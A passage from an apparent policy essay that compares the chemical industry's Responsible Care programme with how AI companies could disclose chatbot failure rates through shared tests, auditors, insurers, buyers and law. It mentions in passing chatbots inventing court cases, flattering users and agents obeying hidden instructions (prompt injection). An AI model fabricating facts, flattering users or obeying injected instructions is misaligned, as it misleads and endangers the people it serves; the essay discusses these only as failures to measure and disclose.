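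King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

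Members improved no faster than other companies. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to belong. The researchers suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because a careless member looked much like a careful one to outsiders.

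The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so companies had some reason to reduce them. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. And the programme may have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants, and later researchers list it among the studies in which self-regulation improved companies' performance.

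From 2005 the association required audits by independent firms, which in principle dealt with the main criticism. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

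One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether it polluted less. A company could pass with good paperwork and average emissions. Similarly, an AI company could pass an audit of its process for writing warnings while its chatbot kept inventing court cases that users believed were real.

Researchers could expose the programme's weakness only because the law already required every large factory to report its emissions in a standard form. Chatbot makers publish no comparable record, so a similar failure among them would be much harder to detect.

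### Why the one-line notice spread

AI companies didn't need an agreement to put "can make mistakes" under nearly every chat box. The line costs almost nothing, may help them in court, and doesn't make one product look worse than another. DeepSeek's new banner in Italy carries much the same warning. A company would have little reason to remove its notice, and competitors and journalists could see the removal the same day.

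Competition can undermine a rule that requires companies to publish comparable failure rates. Each company must pay for a test and may have to repeat it with each new model. Because people can use the results to rank companies, the company that expects to come last has the most to gain by refusing to take part or choosing an easier test. Outsiders can see immediately that a company published no figure, but may need months to discover that a published figure came from an easy test, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

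The decline of medical disclaimers fits this explanation. Companies kept the notice under the chat box but mostly dropped warnings from the answers themselves, where a warning is a greater competitive disadvantage.

### Making the costlier rule hold

A common test would help most with detecting violations. If an outside body ran the same test on every major chatbot and published all the results, a company couldn't choose an easier test or hide a bad score. The industry partly has this for prompt injection, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use Gray Swan's tests, but they still reported different rates for the same OpenAI model.

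The tester would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Otherwise companies could train their models on the test, just as cigarette makers designed filters that did well on smoking machines. This is a concern because Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

Auditors would be useful if they measured failures directly and someone could act on what they found. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The Institute has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry had an easier task, since it had few companies and regulation limited the competition between them. AI also has few large companies, but they compete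 much harder.

King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes rely on clear and impartial checks, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. An auditor the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, so it would be better if the testing body assigned the auditors.

Insurers have their own money at risk. Suppose an insurer charges a law firm $50,000 a year to cover mistakes made with a chatbot whose failure rate is unknown, but would charge $35,000 if an independent tester had found a low rate. The maker's silence then costs each such customer $15,000 a year, which gives customers a good reason to complain or buy from someone else. But insurers can set the lower price only if they have seen enough claims to know how failure rates affect losses. Until then, an insurer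 may prefer to exclude AI from the policy or charge everyone more.

Large buyers can act sooner, because they can refuse to sign a contract without the figures. In the first game, a company gains $2 million by staying silent while its rival warns. If silence lost it more than $2 million in profit from customers who insisted on disclosure, it would keep to the rule even if it didn't care about next year. The high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs suggest that selling to businesses encourages disclosure, though these companies also have no mass-market chatbot whose users they might frighten.

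A large buyer can get a model's failure rates in confidence. A bank would then know how often an agent obeys hidden instructions, while someone using the same model at home would not. Buyers would help the public much more if they required suppliers to publish the results, but they have little reason to do so, and some reason not to if they see the information as an advantage over competitors.

A legal minimum would apply even to companies that no buyer or insurer can influence. If a regulator catches 40% of breaches, the fine must exceed $5 million to outweigh the $2 million that a company gains from silence in the first game. The law would have to require companies to run the test as well as publish the results, or they could avoid bad results by not testing. It should also leave them free to say more, so that they can't use the minimum as a defense, as cigarette companies did with the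 warning label.

The law matters even more in the second game. Buyers and insurers won't necessarily press for a warning about flattery, since a user's damaged friendship costs them nothing. The companies prefer not to warn, and many users enjoy being flattered. If such a warning is worth having, probably only a legislature or regulator will require it. The banners about flattery achieved little, so a legal limit on how flattering a chatbot may be could be a better use of the same effort.

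### Models that anyone can run

A shared rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek can put a banner in its own app but not in an app that another company builds on a DeepSeek model, and a programmer who downloads the model may never see a screen DeepSeek designed. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, so the maker's published failure rates may not describe the version people use.

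The duty to warn therefore has to fall on whoever runs the app, while the maker has a duty to supply the facts. That would work reasonably well for a hospital or a bank, but badly for a small developer who gives away an app and could ignore the rule unnoticed. Such apps also weaken any agreement among the large companies, because users put off by a warning can switch to them.

Open-weight models, however, are easier to test. Researchers can run the exact model without the maker's permission, and a downloaded copy doesn't change, so a failure rate measured in March still describes that copy in December, although attackers may have improved. Outside testing partly makes up for makers who publish little. Among companies that released open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the Transparency Index, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81.

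### What competitors may agree on

Competition law limits how far companies can enforce a rule by themselves. They can usually share safety research or adopt a common test, especially if the test is open to everyone and each company may still publish whatever else it likes. They take a much greater legal risk if they jointly punish a company that breaks the rule, for example by refusing to deal with it. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

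A good motive isn't a complete defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies that agreed to delay a risky feature until they could warn about it properly might face a similar objection, which is another reason to leave enforcement to an outside body.

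Competition law can also protect users when companies agree not to disclose failures. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that agreed to publish no failure rates beyond the legal minimum would run a similar risk. But competition law applies to agreements, so companies generally don't break it if each decides independently that silence is more profitable.
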